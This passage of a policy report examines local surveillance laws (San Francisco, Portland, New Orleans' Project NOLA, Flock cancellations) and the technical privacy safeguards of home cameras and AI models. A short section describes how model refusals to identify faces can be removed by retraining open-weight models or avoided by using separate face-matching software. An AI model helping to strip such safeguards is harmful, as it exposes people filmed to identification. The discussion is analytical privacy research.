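Police then asked for clear permission to use cameras that the city doesn't own. In September 2022, the board voted seven to four to approve a version of the San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2022) for these cameras. It let police watch a private camera live for up to 24 hours, with the owner's consent, during emergencies, large events and some investigations. The board approved this as a 15-month trial, but the department lists an annual report on it for 2024, so it seems to have outlasted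 the trial. The approval rule therefore still let police use private cameras, but made them state their terms in public and accept a time limit on each use.

Until voters approved Proposition E in March 2024, San Francisco police needed the board's approval before using a new tool. The San Francisco Administrative Code now lets them use one for up to a year before they send the board a policy, and they can continue after that unless the board votes to reject it. The measure also made it possible to exempt police cameras and drones from the chapter, but it left the face recognition ban in place.

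Approval had been slow even before the vote. In 2024, five years after the law passed, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors had to amend the rules for existing technology that was "still awaiting approval".

### Private bans in Portland and Baltimore

Portland's ban on some uses of face recognition by private businesses took effect on 1 January 2021. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021) calls it the first such law in the United States. It applies in "places of public accommodation", which offer goods or services to the public, such as shops and hotels.

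Portland's ban on private use of face recognition binds individuals as well as companies, but it doesn't cover their homes. The ordinance, *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, excludes any "private residence" from its definition of a public accommodation. A café can't use a doorbell camera to recognise its customers, but the family upstairs can use the same model to recognise callers. Ring withholds Familiar Faces from Portland anyway, which protects visitors to private homes unless the household installs Frigate.

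Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. A shop that recognised faces for 30 days could owe one successful plaintiff $30,000, plus legal fees if the plaintiff gave 30 days' written notice. But the chapter doesn't assign any agency to look for violations, so a customer would have to find out what the camera's software does before suing.

Baltimore's 2021 law was broader, because it wasn't limited to places open to the public, and harsher, because it made violations a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. It exempted systems that control access to a building or device, and it didn't bind the city's police department, which was then under state control. The law was set to expire on 31 December 2022, and the council let it lapse after less than a year and a half. That was too little time to tell whether anyone would enforce it against a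 homeowner.

### New Orleans and Project NOLA

In December 2020 the New Orleans City Council voted 6–1 to ban face recognition, predictive policing, phone-tracking devices called cell-site simulators, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the council had dropped approval and reporting rules from an earlier draft. A month before the vote, The Lens revealed that city police were getting face recognition results from the FBI and the state police after years of denying that they used the technology.

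The New Orleans City Council reversed much of the ban in July 2022, at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell and during a rise in violence. Police could use face recognition as a last resort to investigate serious crimes after the fact, but they still couldn't scan crowds live.

A private network, Project NOLA, was soon doing that for them. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit in 2009. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, it collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on the property of volunteers, who pay to take part. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* puts the starting fee at $20 a month. Lagarde added live face recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras now have it, mostly in and around the French Quarter.

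These cameras compare passing faces with "hot lists" of about 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. The system produces hundreds of hits on busy days. Even 300 hits would be more than one per listed person, and most of those people presumably don't visit the French Quarter every day. Several cameras may be detecting the same few people repeatedly, or many of the matches may be wrong.

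Police had no contract with Project NOLA. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* explains that individual officers downloaded an app that alerted their phones when a camera found a possible match. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might break the 2022 ordinance. *The Washington Post* revealed the arrangement the next month. Project NOLA continued to send alerts to state police and federal agencies.

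The best evidence for the system came that May, when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA said its cameras found two of them less than ten minutes after state police sent their details, and that this led to one arrest. Supporters could fairly argue that searching recorded video would have been too slow.

Two New Orleans council members proposed an ordinance to legalise live face recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that it covered missing people and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The draft barred use of the data for immigration enforcement, but a new Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse certain requests from immigration agents. The restriction might therefore have failed to keep the data from those agents once the city held it. The council postponed the vote several times, and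 one of the sponsors withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

In September 2025, Project NOLA itself ended officers' remote access to all its cameras because footage of a homicide had gone to a television producer. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the group restored remote viewing and playback after a meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November, but not the live alerts. The head of a private non-profit was deciding what police could watch while the council was still debating the rules.

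The pause probably did not end police use of the network's face recognition. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. They show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying that these requests weren't a "use" of face recognition. He has received no records from after November, so Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026.

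Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. Hosts do have real power over their own cameras, but each can remove only one out of thousands, and the people walking underneath have no such control. Hosts also don't choose who goes on the hot lists. Wollenweber told Stanley that when somebody under arrest appeared to belong to a gang, staff had looked up the person's associates on social media and added their pictures to the lists.

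Kirkpatrick supports live face recognition but wants the city to run it, because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." The ACLU of Louisiana opposes it whether the city or a private group runs it. Its advocacy director, Sarah Whittington, says that without a clearer ban the city has "defaulted to a private model", but she warns that state or federal authorities could take over a system the city built. Public records laws would apply to a city system and mostly don't apply to Project NOLA, but a city would find it harder than Project NOLA to refuse demands from the state.

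The city has been more cautious about other police technology in 2026. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously in August to require quarterly public reports on police drones. On 31 August city leaders decided not to apply for a federal grant for high-tech policing. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) explains that the $300 million programme requires cities to cooperate with deportations. Neither decision limits Project NOLA.

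### The cities that dropped Flock

Many more local governments have ended a contract than passed a ban. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists 284 local governments that cancelled or didn't renew a contract for licence-plate readers between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. It covers every supplier, but all 30 entries for October concern Flock. Newburgh, New York, appears twice, so the true total may be slightly lower.

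Most of the cancellations are recent. EFF counted at least 23 places that ended or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. TechSpot (2026) reports that another group, Secure Justice, counted 90 cancellations in August 2026, four times as many as in July.

Local officials gave several reasons:

- **Outside access.** Cave Creek, Arizona, concluded that it couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once other agencies could search its data. Santa Cruz, California, left after Flock told it that agencies outside the state had been able to search its records.
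- **Misuse by officers.** Chesterton, Indiana, ended its programme after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal.
- **Money.** Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Hewitt, Texas, lost state funding for its programme.
- **Public opposition.** Police in Tewksbury, Massachusetts, said the technology lacked the community support it needed.

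Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, reports that Tempe, Arizona, quit Flock even though its monthly audits had turned up no misuse. The mayor agreed that the cameras helped police but decided that "the risk of misuse is too great". Republican-leaning Cave Creek quit three hours after Democratic-leaning Tempe.

Some cancellations may lead to others, because each departure leaves the remaining towns with fewer shared records to search. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the system had become "less useful" as other governments left.

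The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Florida barred plate readers from state highways in August 2026 and that the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Los Angeles police announced in July that they wouldn't renew their Flock contract, but were still negotiating with the company in September.

Other places have kept their cameras. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) names Dunwoody, Georgia, as one. The town of Newburgh still uses Flock, although the neighbouring city of the same name doesn't. Oakland, California, voted in December 2025 to expand its Flock system, a month after a lawsuit over how the city shared the system's data.

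Flock says new city partnerships have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in almost eight months, which at that ratio would imply about 1,650 new partnerships. The claim is hard to check because Flock hasn't published the number of new partnerships, and news reports gave its reach as "more than 5,000" cities or communities in both March and September. The 284 cancellations amount to less than 6% of 5,000, but they have changed how Flock treats its remaining customers. During the backlash, it cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven.

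Cancelling a contract is quicker than passing an ordinance, and in many places a police chief or sheriff did it alone. A successor can sign a new contract just as easily. To prevent this, El Paso, Texas, prohibited officials from installing such cameras again without the council's approval. A cancellation also covers only the government's own cameras, so Flock's private customers can keep theirs on the same streets.

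### Do police and companies comply?

Police have often avoided bans by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco police had done this at least five times since the city's ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches despite that city's ban. San Francisco's department admitted that its requests broke the law, but the city imposed no penalty. A reporting rule exposed the requests, which the department had disclosed in a report to the Board of Supervisors.

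A city can also follow its own rules and still lose control of its data through a supplier. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) gives examples in its review of the city's surveillance technology. In August 2025, an Illinois state audit found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to license plate data. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that police had ordered it to shut down, and the department learned of this from a member of the public.

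In most of these cases, somebody outside the police department discovered the problem. The cities that dropped Flock couldn't have learned what other agencies did with their data by auditing only their own officers. Leaving enforcement to the department under investigation is also risky. In New Orleans, the department could dismiss Wollenweber's complaint by interpreting "use" narrowly. State officials have more power, and California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, alleging that it had illegally shared plate data with federal agencies.

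Elected officials and voters can also weaken a law openly. New Orleans weakened its full ban on face recognition after about 19 months, and San Francisco stopped requiring advance approval of new police technology after less than five years. Fear of crime contributed to both changes. Supporters can reasonably say that this is how democracy should work, but it means a local ban gives the people filmed little assurance of lasting protection.

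It's hard to say how much surveillance these laws have prevented. Live face recognition is rare in American policing, even though most cities have never banned it. Stanley traces the restraint partly to Tampa, Florida, where police tried the technology in 2001. Their logs showed many errors and no correct identifications of people in the police database. Departments have also feared a public backlash. Local bans may have strengthened that fear, but they can't fully explain the restraint.

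### Does the wording cover a vision agent?

Most of these laws predate the current vision-language models, and lawmakers were mainly worried about faces when they wrote them. San Francisco defines face recognition as a process that helps identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". A search for a red jacket, a violin case or a limp doesn't meet that definition, even if it finds the right person.

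Portland's definition is narrower in that it describes an automated search that compares a "probe image" with a collection of other images. If a shopkeeper types "bearded man with a scar on his cheek", the software compares words with pictures and there is no probe image, so the ban probably doesn't apply. San Francisco's definition doesn't require a probe image, and a court could decide that this search helps to identify a man by his face.

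New Orleans came closest to anticipating vision agents. Its 2020 ban covered software "capable of tracking people and/or objects" by colour, size, speed, path, clothing, accessories or "any other trait that can be used for tracking purposes". The council was thinking of BriefCam, a program the city had used to search video for people matching a description. The wording fits natural-language search just as well, and "any other trait" would probably include how someone walks.

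| What the software does | San Francisco's rules for city agencies | Portland's private ban | New Orleans' 2020 rules for city agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a photograph of a face | Banned | Banned in a shop, not in a home | Banned |
| Searches for "red jacket" | Not banned, but approval rules apply | Not covered | Banned |
| Recognises somebody's walk | Not banned, but approval rules apply | Not covered | Probably banned |
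| Searches for "bearded man with a scar" | Possibly banned | Probably not covered | Banned |

A draft policy would give New Orleans police more freedom than the last column suggests. The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022) repeats the broad definition but allows such tracking with a lieutenant's approval. It also requires that the software not "rely on or capture personally identifiable features". A vision-language model would have trouble meeting that condition because it normally receives the whole picture, including the face.

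San Francisco's approval rules are broader than its ban. SFPUC's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance*, a summary by the city's water and power utility, describes surveillance technology as software or a device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to handle information that can be associated with a person or group. Because the definition includes "used", a general chatbot would seem to qualify once an officer uploads doorbell footage and asks who appears in it, even though it wasn't designed for surveillance. But under Proposition E, police could do this for a year before the board had any say.

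None of these approval rules binds a resident who runs the same model at home, but cities differ on when police can accept what the model finds. San Francisco lets an agency receive face recognition results that it didn't ask for if it records them in its annual report. The Berkeley Municipal Code allows such evidence in a specific investigation if the city had "not intentionally solicited" it. New Orleans' 2020 exception was stricter because it excluded evidence produced "with the knowledge of" the city as well as at its request.

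If a resident's recorder recognises a burglar from a news report and the resident emails the clip to police, all three texts would probably allow police to use it. But if an officer sent the resident a photograph and asked for matches, Berkeley's law would prohibit the request, because it bars the city from requesting face recognition as well as using it. The excuse that New Orleans police gave Wollenweber would therefore not be valid in Berkeley.

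Project NOLA operates between those two cases. Lagarde follows police announcements, adds wanted people to his lists and sends the department what he calls "unsolicited" tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, has compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The comparison works for a single call about a crime in progress, but less well for a system that checks every face on 200 cameras against a list, which no neighbour could do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that surveillance by "the community" will let police avoid the legal limits on their own searches.

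Vision agents could make it common for residents to run face recognition on their own cameras and send the results to police, without anyone building a network. If police post a suspect's photograph and ask the public for help, hundreds of residents could have their recorders search for the face that evening. Police would have asked for tips but not for face recognition, and it is unclear under the ordinances whether they could use the results.

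## Which technical safeguards survive when the owner runs the model?

City ordinances leave most residents free to run any model they like on their own cameras. The remaining limits are mostly technical, such as encryption, default settings and restrictions built into models. Companies designed many of these safeguards for services that they run themselves. Four questions help show how much protection is left when the owner runs the model instead:

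1. Who has to act for the safeguard to work?
2. Does it work offline?
3. Can the owner remove it?
4. Does it protect the owner or the person filmed?

A strong password works offline and keeps strangers out of the recorder, but it doesn't protect a courier from the owner, who knows the password.

### How Ring's new encryption works

Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (white paper, 26 August 2026) describes the company's new default encryption, TAKE, in which the key that encrypts a camera's video changes every five minutes. A root key produces 24-hour keys, which produce one-hour keys, which produce the five-minute keys. Anyone with a 24-hour key can work out all the keys below it, but nobody can use a five-minute key to work out the keys above it.

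Each camera has an encryption group whose members can derive its keys. The group includes the camera, the owner's phones and, under TAKE, Ring's cloud. Only the owner's apps and browsers can add the cloud to the group or remove it. Ring's copy of the root secrets never leaves a secure enclave, which staff can't log in to.

However, Ring analyses the video outside the enclave. When a Ring service needs to describe a clip, the enclave gives it the five-minute key, and the service decrypts the clip. Ring says the service keeps the key in memory and overwrites it afterwards. The company is "exploring" whether to run these services inside enclaves too.

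As each key passes 24 hours, the enclave replaces the secret behind it:

new secret = f(old secret)

The function f is practically impossible to reverse, so Ring can't recover the expired keys once the new secret has overwritten the old one. The database has no backups. Each record also carries a signature that only the enclave can produce, so altering a record to postpone the deletion would leave evidence.

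The owner's devices keep their own keys. If the owner plays an old clip, the app sends Ring the key it needs to prepare the video, and Ring discards that key when it finishes. Ring can't fetch keys from the app. But the app sends keys from whichever level of the key hierarchy covers the period requested. A search through the past month could give Ring about thirty 24-hour keys, which would let it decrypt about 8,600 five-minute stretches of video until the search ends.

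Older cameras can't encrypt video with TAKE themselves, so Ring's servers first receive the video and then encrypt it with TAKE.

Amazon compares Ring to a lock maker that doesn't keep a copy of the customer's key. A closer comparison would be a locksmith who keeps a copy for a day and borrows the key again for later jobs. In the EFF article *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call the system at best a "speed bump" to accessing video. In a personal blog post, *Ring TAKE encryption*, Folgner (2026) is more positive: "Policies get rewritten in an afternoon. A destroyed key is gone." He also notes that the white paper contains no independent audit.

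Both assessments have merit, because the protection changes after the first day. It depends at first on access rules that Ring writes and enforces, and then on cryptography, provided that Ring built the system as described. PPC Land (2026) points out that outsiders can check such a promise only if the company publishes proof of what software its enclave is running. Ring's paper describes checks of this kind between its own systems, but not a way for customers to repeat them.

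### What happens to one clip

Suppose a doorbell records a courier at 14:10 on Monday. The table shows what happens to the clip under TAKE, under Ring's optional end-to-end encryption, and on a home recorder that runs a model locally and uses no cloud service.

| Moment | TAKE | End-to-end encryption | Home recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:10 | Ring receives the encrypted clip and can unlock the key | Ring receives the encrypted clip but no key | The recorder saves the clip |
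| Monday evening | Ring's services can open it for features that are switched on | Ring can't open it | Anyone with access to the recorder can open it |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Ring has deleted its key | Ring still has no key | No change |
| The next Monday, when the owner watches | The app lends Ring a key | The owner's device decrypts the clip alone | The owner opens the file |
| Police go to the company | Encrypted file and account details | Encrypted file and account details | No video |
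| Police go to the owner | Readable clip | Readable clip | Readable clip, and perhaps years of captions |

The entry for police and TAKE is based on what Ring says it will hand over. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* state that the company can access only videos that are protected by neither TAKE nor end-to-end encryption. This seems to conflict with the white paper, which describes services that decrypt TAKE videos throughout the first day. Ring may mean that it has no approved way to extract a clip from those services for police. If so, it could build one, and it is unclear whether a court could force it to.

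The difference matters most in emergencies, since police looking for a kidnapped child usually want footage from the past few hours. If Ring follows the guidelines literally, it can't give police a TAKE video even while its own software can describe what the video shows. The guidelines still include a procedure for disclosing video in emergencies, but it may now be useful only for video from customers without TAKE.

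According to a Ring spokesperson in Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, the company would also hand over encrypted video files in response to valid legal process. The files are unreadable without the keys, which are still on the owner's phone. Police can therefore still get the footage, but, as EFF wrote of Ring's end-to-end encryption in 2021, they have to bring a warrant to the owner instead of going to Amazon without the owner's knowledge.

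Neither kind of encryption necessarily covers the descriptions and search data that the software has already produced. Ring's white paper sets a deadline for deleting keys but none for deleting this data. Ring can still give police "non-video information", which includes basic subscriber details and could also include a caption such as "courier in a blue jacket, 14:10". Ring's guidelines may treat such a caption as content, which would require a warrant, but the only content they mention is videos and recordings of customer service calls.

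End-to-end encryption also gives visitors some protection that TAKE doesn't. Ring's *Using video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists 20 features that stop working when encryption is on, including Familiar Faces, Video Search and written descriptions. The list seems slightly out of date, since the white paper says round-the-clock recording now works. An encrypted camera still records a courier at the door, but Ring's cloud can't make a faceprint or a caption from the video.

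That benefit exists only because Ring analyses the footage in its cloud. If the owner also sends footage from a suitable camera to a model at home, that model can describe and recognise the courier. Even strong encryption of the company's copy doesn't prevent this, because the owner can always open the footage.

### How far has the rollout gone?

Ring began introducing TAKE in phases in September 2026 and notifies customers when they can enrol. It will become the default only when the rollout is complete, and Amazon has given no date for that. No public figures show how many customers have it.

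Switching to TAKE protects only new recordings. Clips recorded before a customer enrolled stay under the old system, which lets Ring's cloud open them, until they are deleted. PPC Land notes that Ring hasn't said how many people use end-to-end encryption, though it has offered the option since 2021. Buyers who don't want to wait can choose from several competing cameras that can work offline, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

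### How Apple's design compares

Ring's customers have to give up alerts and recognition of familiar faces to prevent the company from opening their stored video. Apple avoids part of this trade-off because its home hub analyses clips before they leave the house. The owner keeps those features even though Apple can't open the stored video.

Apple's newer descriptions and searches are less private because they also use its Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how a phone verifies, before sending a request, that the server is running software Apple has listed in a public log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

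Private Cloud Compute is easier to check than TAKE, and it does the analysis inside the protected system. Apple needs the data only while it processes a request, but Ring's services can open a clip at any time in its first day. Customers of both companies still rely on hardware they can't examine themselves.

Apple's design benefits the owner more than the person filmed. Face recognition runs on the hub, so Apple's encryption doesn't prevent it, and a visitor whose face is in the owner's photo library may still be named in the log.

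### Safeguards inside the model

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as naming a stranger from a photograph. This behavior is stored in the model's parameters, so it works offline. It is also one of the few safeguards meant to protect the person filmed. But the owner can switch to a model that refuses far less often.

Owners can also alter an open-weight model by training it further, or download a version that somebody else has altered. Researchers have tried to make refusals survive this, with limited success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two methods meant to resist such retraining and found that small changes to the retraining procedure defeated them. They warned that a safeguard can easily seem more durable than it is if its developers test it against too few attacks.

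Leaving knowledge out of a model seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of that material, but they could still use the missing information when the prompt included it.

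That exception makes filtering poorly suited to cameras. A home model doesn't need to have learned who the courier is, because the owner supplies the footage and can add a reference picture. Both studies tested text models, so they don't show exactly how long a refusal to identify faces would last.

Home systems can also avoid a vision-language model's refusal to name strangers without altering the model. In Frigate, a separate program matches faces, so nobody has to ask the model to name anyone. For the restriction to hold, developers would have to build it into every program that can compare faces, including older ones people have already downloaded.

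A licence can be enforced only if somebody finds out about a violation. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids people to infer private or sensitive information about others without the legal right to do so. Meta can't see what a model does on an offline computer, and the policy evidently didn't stop Llama 3.2 from judging nearly every face in Khazaie and colleagues' test. A licence has more effect on a company that sells recorders with the model inside, because Meta can buy a recorder, test it and sue.

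Filters on queries are even easier to remove. Ring's filter runs on the company's servers, but a filter on a home recorder runs on the owner's own computer. A filter that checks typed words also can't assess a search that uses a picture of the person the owner wants to find.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Works offline? | Can the owner remove it? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to identify people | Model developer | Yes | Yes, by changing or altering the model | Person filmed |
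| Usage licence | Model developer, after learning of a violation | Only on paper | The owner can ignore it | Mainly the person filmed |
| Query filter on a company's server | Company | No | Yes, by running a model at home | Mainly the person filmed |
| Query filter on a home recorder | Software developer | Yes | Yes | Mainly the person filmed |

### Safeguards in the camera and recorder

Many safeguards in cameras and recorders work without an internet connection. They differ mainly in how easily the owner can remove them and whom they protect.

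| Safeguard | Who has to act | Can the owner remove it? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy zones | Owner | Yes | Neighbours and passers-by |
| Blurring by default | Manufacturer or software developer | Yes | Person filmed |
| Face matching off by default | Manufacturer or software developer | Yes | Person filmed |
| Short retention of video and text | Manufacturer or software developer | Yes, but not for data already deleted | Owner and person filmed |
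| Query log | Software developer, and somebody who reads it | Usually, if the owner runs the recorder | Other members of the household |
| Recording light | Manufacturer | Yes, with tape | Person filmed |
| Signed software | Manufacturer | Not easily on the same device | Mainly the owner |
| Separate accounts | Software developer and owner | Yes | Other members of the household |

A privacy zone is a part of the picture that the owner blocks out, such as a neighbour's window. It gives firm protection if the camera blacks out the area before sending the video anywhere, because the model never receives those pixels. But the neighbour has to trust the owner to draw the zone and leave it there. Owners can also confuse privacy zones with other settings, such as Frigate's motion masks, which stop movement in an area from triggering detection but leave the area visible in the recording.

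A limit built into a camera can be harder to remove if the camera runs only software carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This check keeps out an intruder's software and can also stop the owner from disabling the limit. But many cameras can send ordinary video to a recorder, and the camera's check does not cover the recorder's software. If the recorder does the blurring, the owner can replace that software and get clear pictures again.

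Locking a camera in this way can also harm privacy. A strict lock prevents owners from replacing the manufacturer's software, which some do to keep their footage away from the company or to keep the camera secure after the company stops updating it.

Leaving face matching off by default protects visitors only until an owner turns it on. Ring's Familiar Faces is already optional, but only the camera's owner can choose whether to use it. Folgner describes a lawsuit by a Virginia man who has never owned a Ring camera and alleges that the feature scanned his face while he was visiting friends.

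Short retention works differently because the owner can't recover data that has already been deleted. If a recorder deletes everything after 30 days, an owner who becomes suspicious of a neighbour in July can't look up the neighbour's visits from May. The rule has to cover captions, embeddings and number plates as well as video. At 200 captions a day, a 30-day limit leaves 6,000 on the recorder instead of the 73,000 that would build up in a year, so a thief or a police search would also find less.

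A recorder could encrypt each day's records under a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, much as Ring does. Any fragments left on the disk would then be unreadable. Destroying the key wouldn't affect copies outside the recorder, such as clips in a chat, and an owner who wanted a permanent archive could turn the feature off in advance.

A recording light is the only safeguard in the table that informs visitors directly. It shows that a camera is recording, but not whether a model is counting visits or matching faces. If the light is always on, a regular visitor learns nothing new from it. People also disable such lights. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the light meant to warn people near Meta's camera glasses.

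### Accounts and logs within a household

Separate accounts let a household see who has access to a camera and remove one person without locking out everyone else. TAKE supports this fairly well, since a person the owner adds can't watch recordings from before they joined and loses access when the owner removes them. Ring's strongest protection, end-to-end encryption, doesn't allow shared users, so a couple who choose it may end up sharing one login, which makes it harder to tell which of them did what.

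Moving to TAKE can also preserve access that the owner has forgotten. To make the change easy, Ring adds every app signed in to the account at that moment, so a former partner's phone that is still signed in gets the keys too. Owners can check the list of devices afterwards and verify each one by scanning a code. TAKE also stores a recovery key on compatible cameras by default, which can restore access for somebody who signs in to the account and stands near the camera, so an owner who removes a former partner's phone should also change the password.

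Ring's Activity Log records each device that joins or leaves a camera's group, and the other members' devices can detect any alteration to an entry. The log could expose a partner who secretly added a phone, but it covers only changes in access and encryption, not who watched a clip or what they searched for.

A log of searches would be more useful against misuse at home. But if one person controls the recorder, they can delete the log or turn it off. Software could make deletion harder by keeping copies on the phones of everyone in the household. The person in control could still install different software, and couriers and neighbours would not receive copies. The log would also create new private information, because it would show whom each member of the household has searched for.

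### How well does blurring work?

Blurring a face makes it harder to recognise but doesn't always remove the identifying information. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) tested 15 methods of disguising faces and at least partly reversed 11 of them. Software can learn how a method changes faces and then reconstruct something close to the original. A solid black box is safer because it leaves no facial detail to reconstruct.

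The software also has to find the face in every frame. Suppose it analyses a one-minute visit at five frames a second and misses the face in 1% of the frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one clear frame remains is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

Misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, for example when somebody turns their head, so the real chance is probably lower. But one good frame can be enough for a match.

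Even when a person's face is perfectly disguised, the rest of them remains visible, and software like that of Fernando and colleagues can follow people by their whole appearance. A neighbour who wears a distinctive coat and leaves at 7:40 every morning is easy to recognise even with a black box over their face.

Blurring protects people most when the camera does it before any other analysis and the software discards the original. If a recorder makes a faceprint before it blurs the picture, the saved clip looks anonymous, but the recorder can still recognise the person. A buyer who sees blurred faces on the screen cannot tell which step came first.

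### Can a model write the privacy rules?

A fixed rule such as "blur every face" can be too strict for a family watching a toddler and still fail to protect a guest who has left medical papers on the table. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Generating Fine-Grained Visual Privacy* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write rules that suit the situation. The paper is mainly about smart glasses, but the same rules could apply to an indoor camera.

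The researchers used pictures and videos from three existing collections and paired each scene with a user profile, such as a "privacy fundamentalist", who wants strict protection, or someone unconcerned. The model then proposed what to hide. For example, when a child did a cartwheel while an adult stood partly in view, it proposed hiding both. Other AI models and 36 human evaluators rated how appropriate the proposals were, from 1 to 5.

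| Model | Average score from AI models | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.69 | 3.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o | 3.28 | 3.25 |

The 7B model's score is the most relevant to home systems because a model of that size can run on an ordinary graphics card. People rated its rules only 0.39 points below those of a model ten times as large. A home recorder could therefore generate such rules offline.

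These scores measure whether a proposal seemed sensible, not whether software found and hid everything it was supposed to or whether anyone could still recognise the people in the result. A score of 4 doesn't mean that 80% of the rules were right. The rules also followed the user's profile, not the wishes of the other people in the scene. An owner unconcerned about privacy would get loose rules for guests who care a great deal about it, and could switch the system off entirely.

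### How much do defaults matter?

The case for protective defaults is that most people never change them. Fewer than 2% of Ring's customers opted in to two-factor authentication in 2019, even though it protected their own homes. They would have even less reason to look for a setting that protects a courier. TAKE will eventually reach customers who would never have turned on end-to-end encryption, so it may do more for privacy overall than a stronger option that few people use.

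The case against relying on protective defaults is that any owner can change them, and the owners most likely to do so include those with the most reason to watch somebody. A protective default can also give visitors false confidence, since they can't tell whether it is still on. Defaults make useful features harder to find too, so a blind owner who wants to know which friend is at the door would first have to discover face matching and turn it on.

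The effect on passers-by depends heavily on how many owners want the feature. Take again the example of somebody who walks past 40 homes, 27% of which have a video doorbell. If all the doorbells matched faces by default and nearly every owner left the setting alone, the person would almost certainly pass one that did. If matching were off by default and only 2% of owners turned it on, the chance would be:

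1 − (1 − 0.27 × 0.02)^40 = 0.19

If a quarter of owners turned on face matching, the chance would rise to 94%. The 2% figure is probably too low for face matching, because recognising friends and family is a selling point, while two-factor authentication makes logging in slower. Defaults best protect passers-by from features that few owners care about.

If a woman's former partner owns the doorbell camera across the street, her exposure depends on his settings rather than on these averages, and he may well be one of the few owners who turned on face matching.

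## Which laws bind camera owners and manufacturers?

A woman whose former partner films her front door from across the street can't change the settings on his camera, but she may be able to take him to court, though her chances depend heavily on where she lives. In Europe, data protection law can bind a householder who films a public street. American law puts most privacy duties on companies and restricts householders only for specific acts, such as filming through a bathroom window.

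### When a home camera stops being a household matter

European data protection law doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so people don't need a legal reason to keep a personal address book. The leading case on whether this household exemption covers home cameras is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014).

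Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his home in the Czech Republic in October 2007 because somebody had repeatedly broken the windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. Within two days a catapult shot broke another window, and the recording helped police identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people without their consent, hadn't informed them and hadn't registered the system, and it fined him, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

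The judges held that a recognisable image of a person is personal data and that storing it on a hard disk is automatic processing. They read the exemption for "purely personal or household" activity narrowly because of the word "purely". Ryneš's camera fell outside the exemption because it covered "even partially, a public space" and so pointed outwards from his private setting.

Ryneš kept the footage on his own disk, where new recordings overwrote the old ones. Only he had access, and no company was involved. Storing and processing footage at home therefore doesn't exempt a camera from European law.

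The ruling does not ban cameras that film the street. A court can still accept that an owner has a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, and can excuse him from informing every passer-by if that would take disproportionate effort. The Court of Justice left the Czech court to apply this to Ryneš. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the old directive in 2018 but kept the exemption in almost the same words, so the reasoning still applies.

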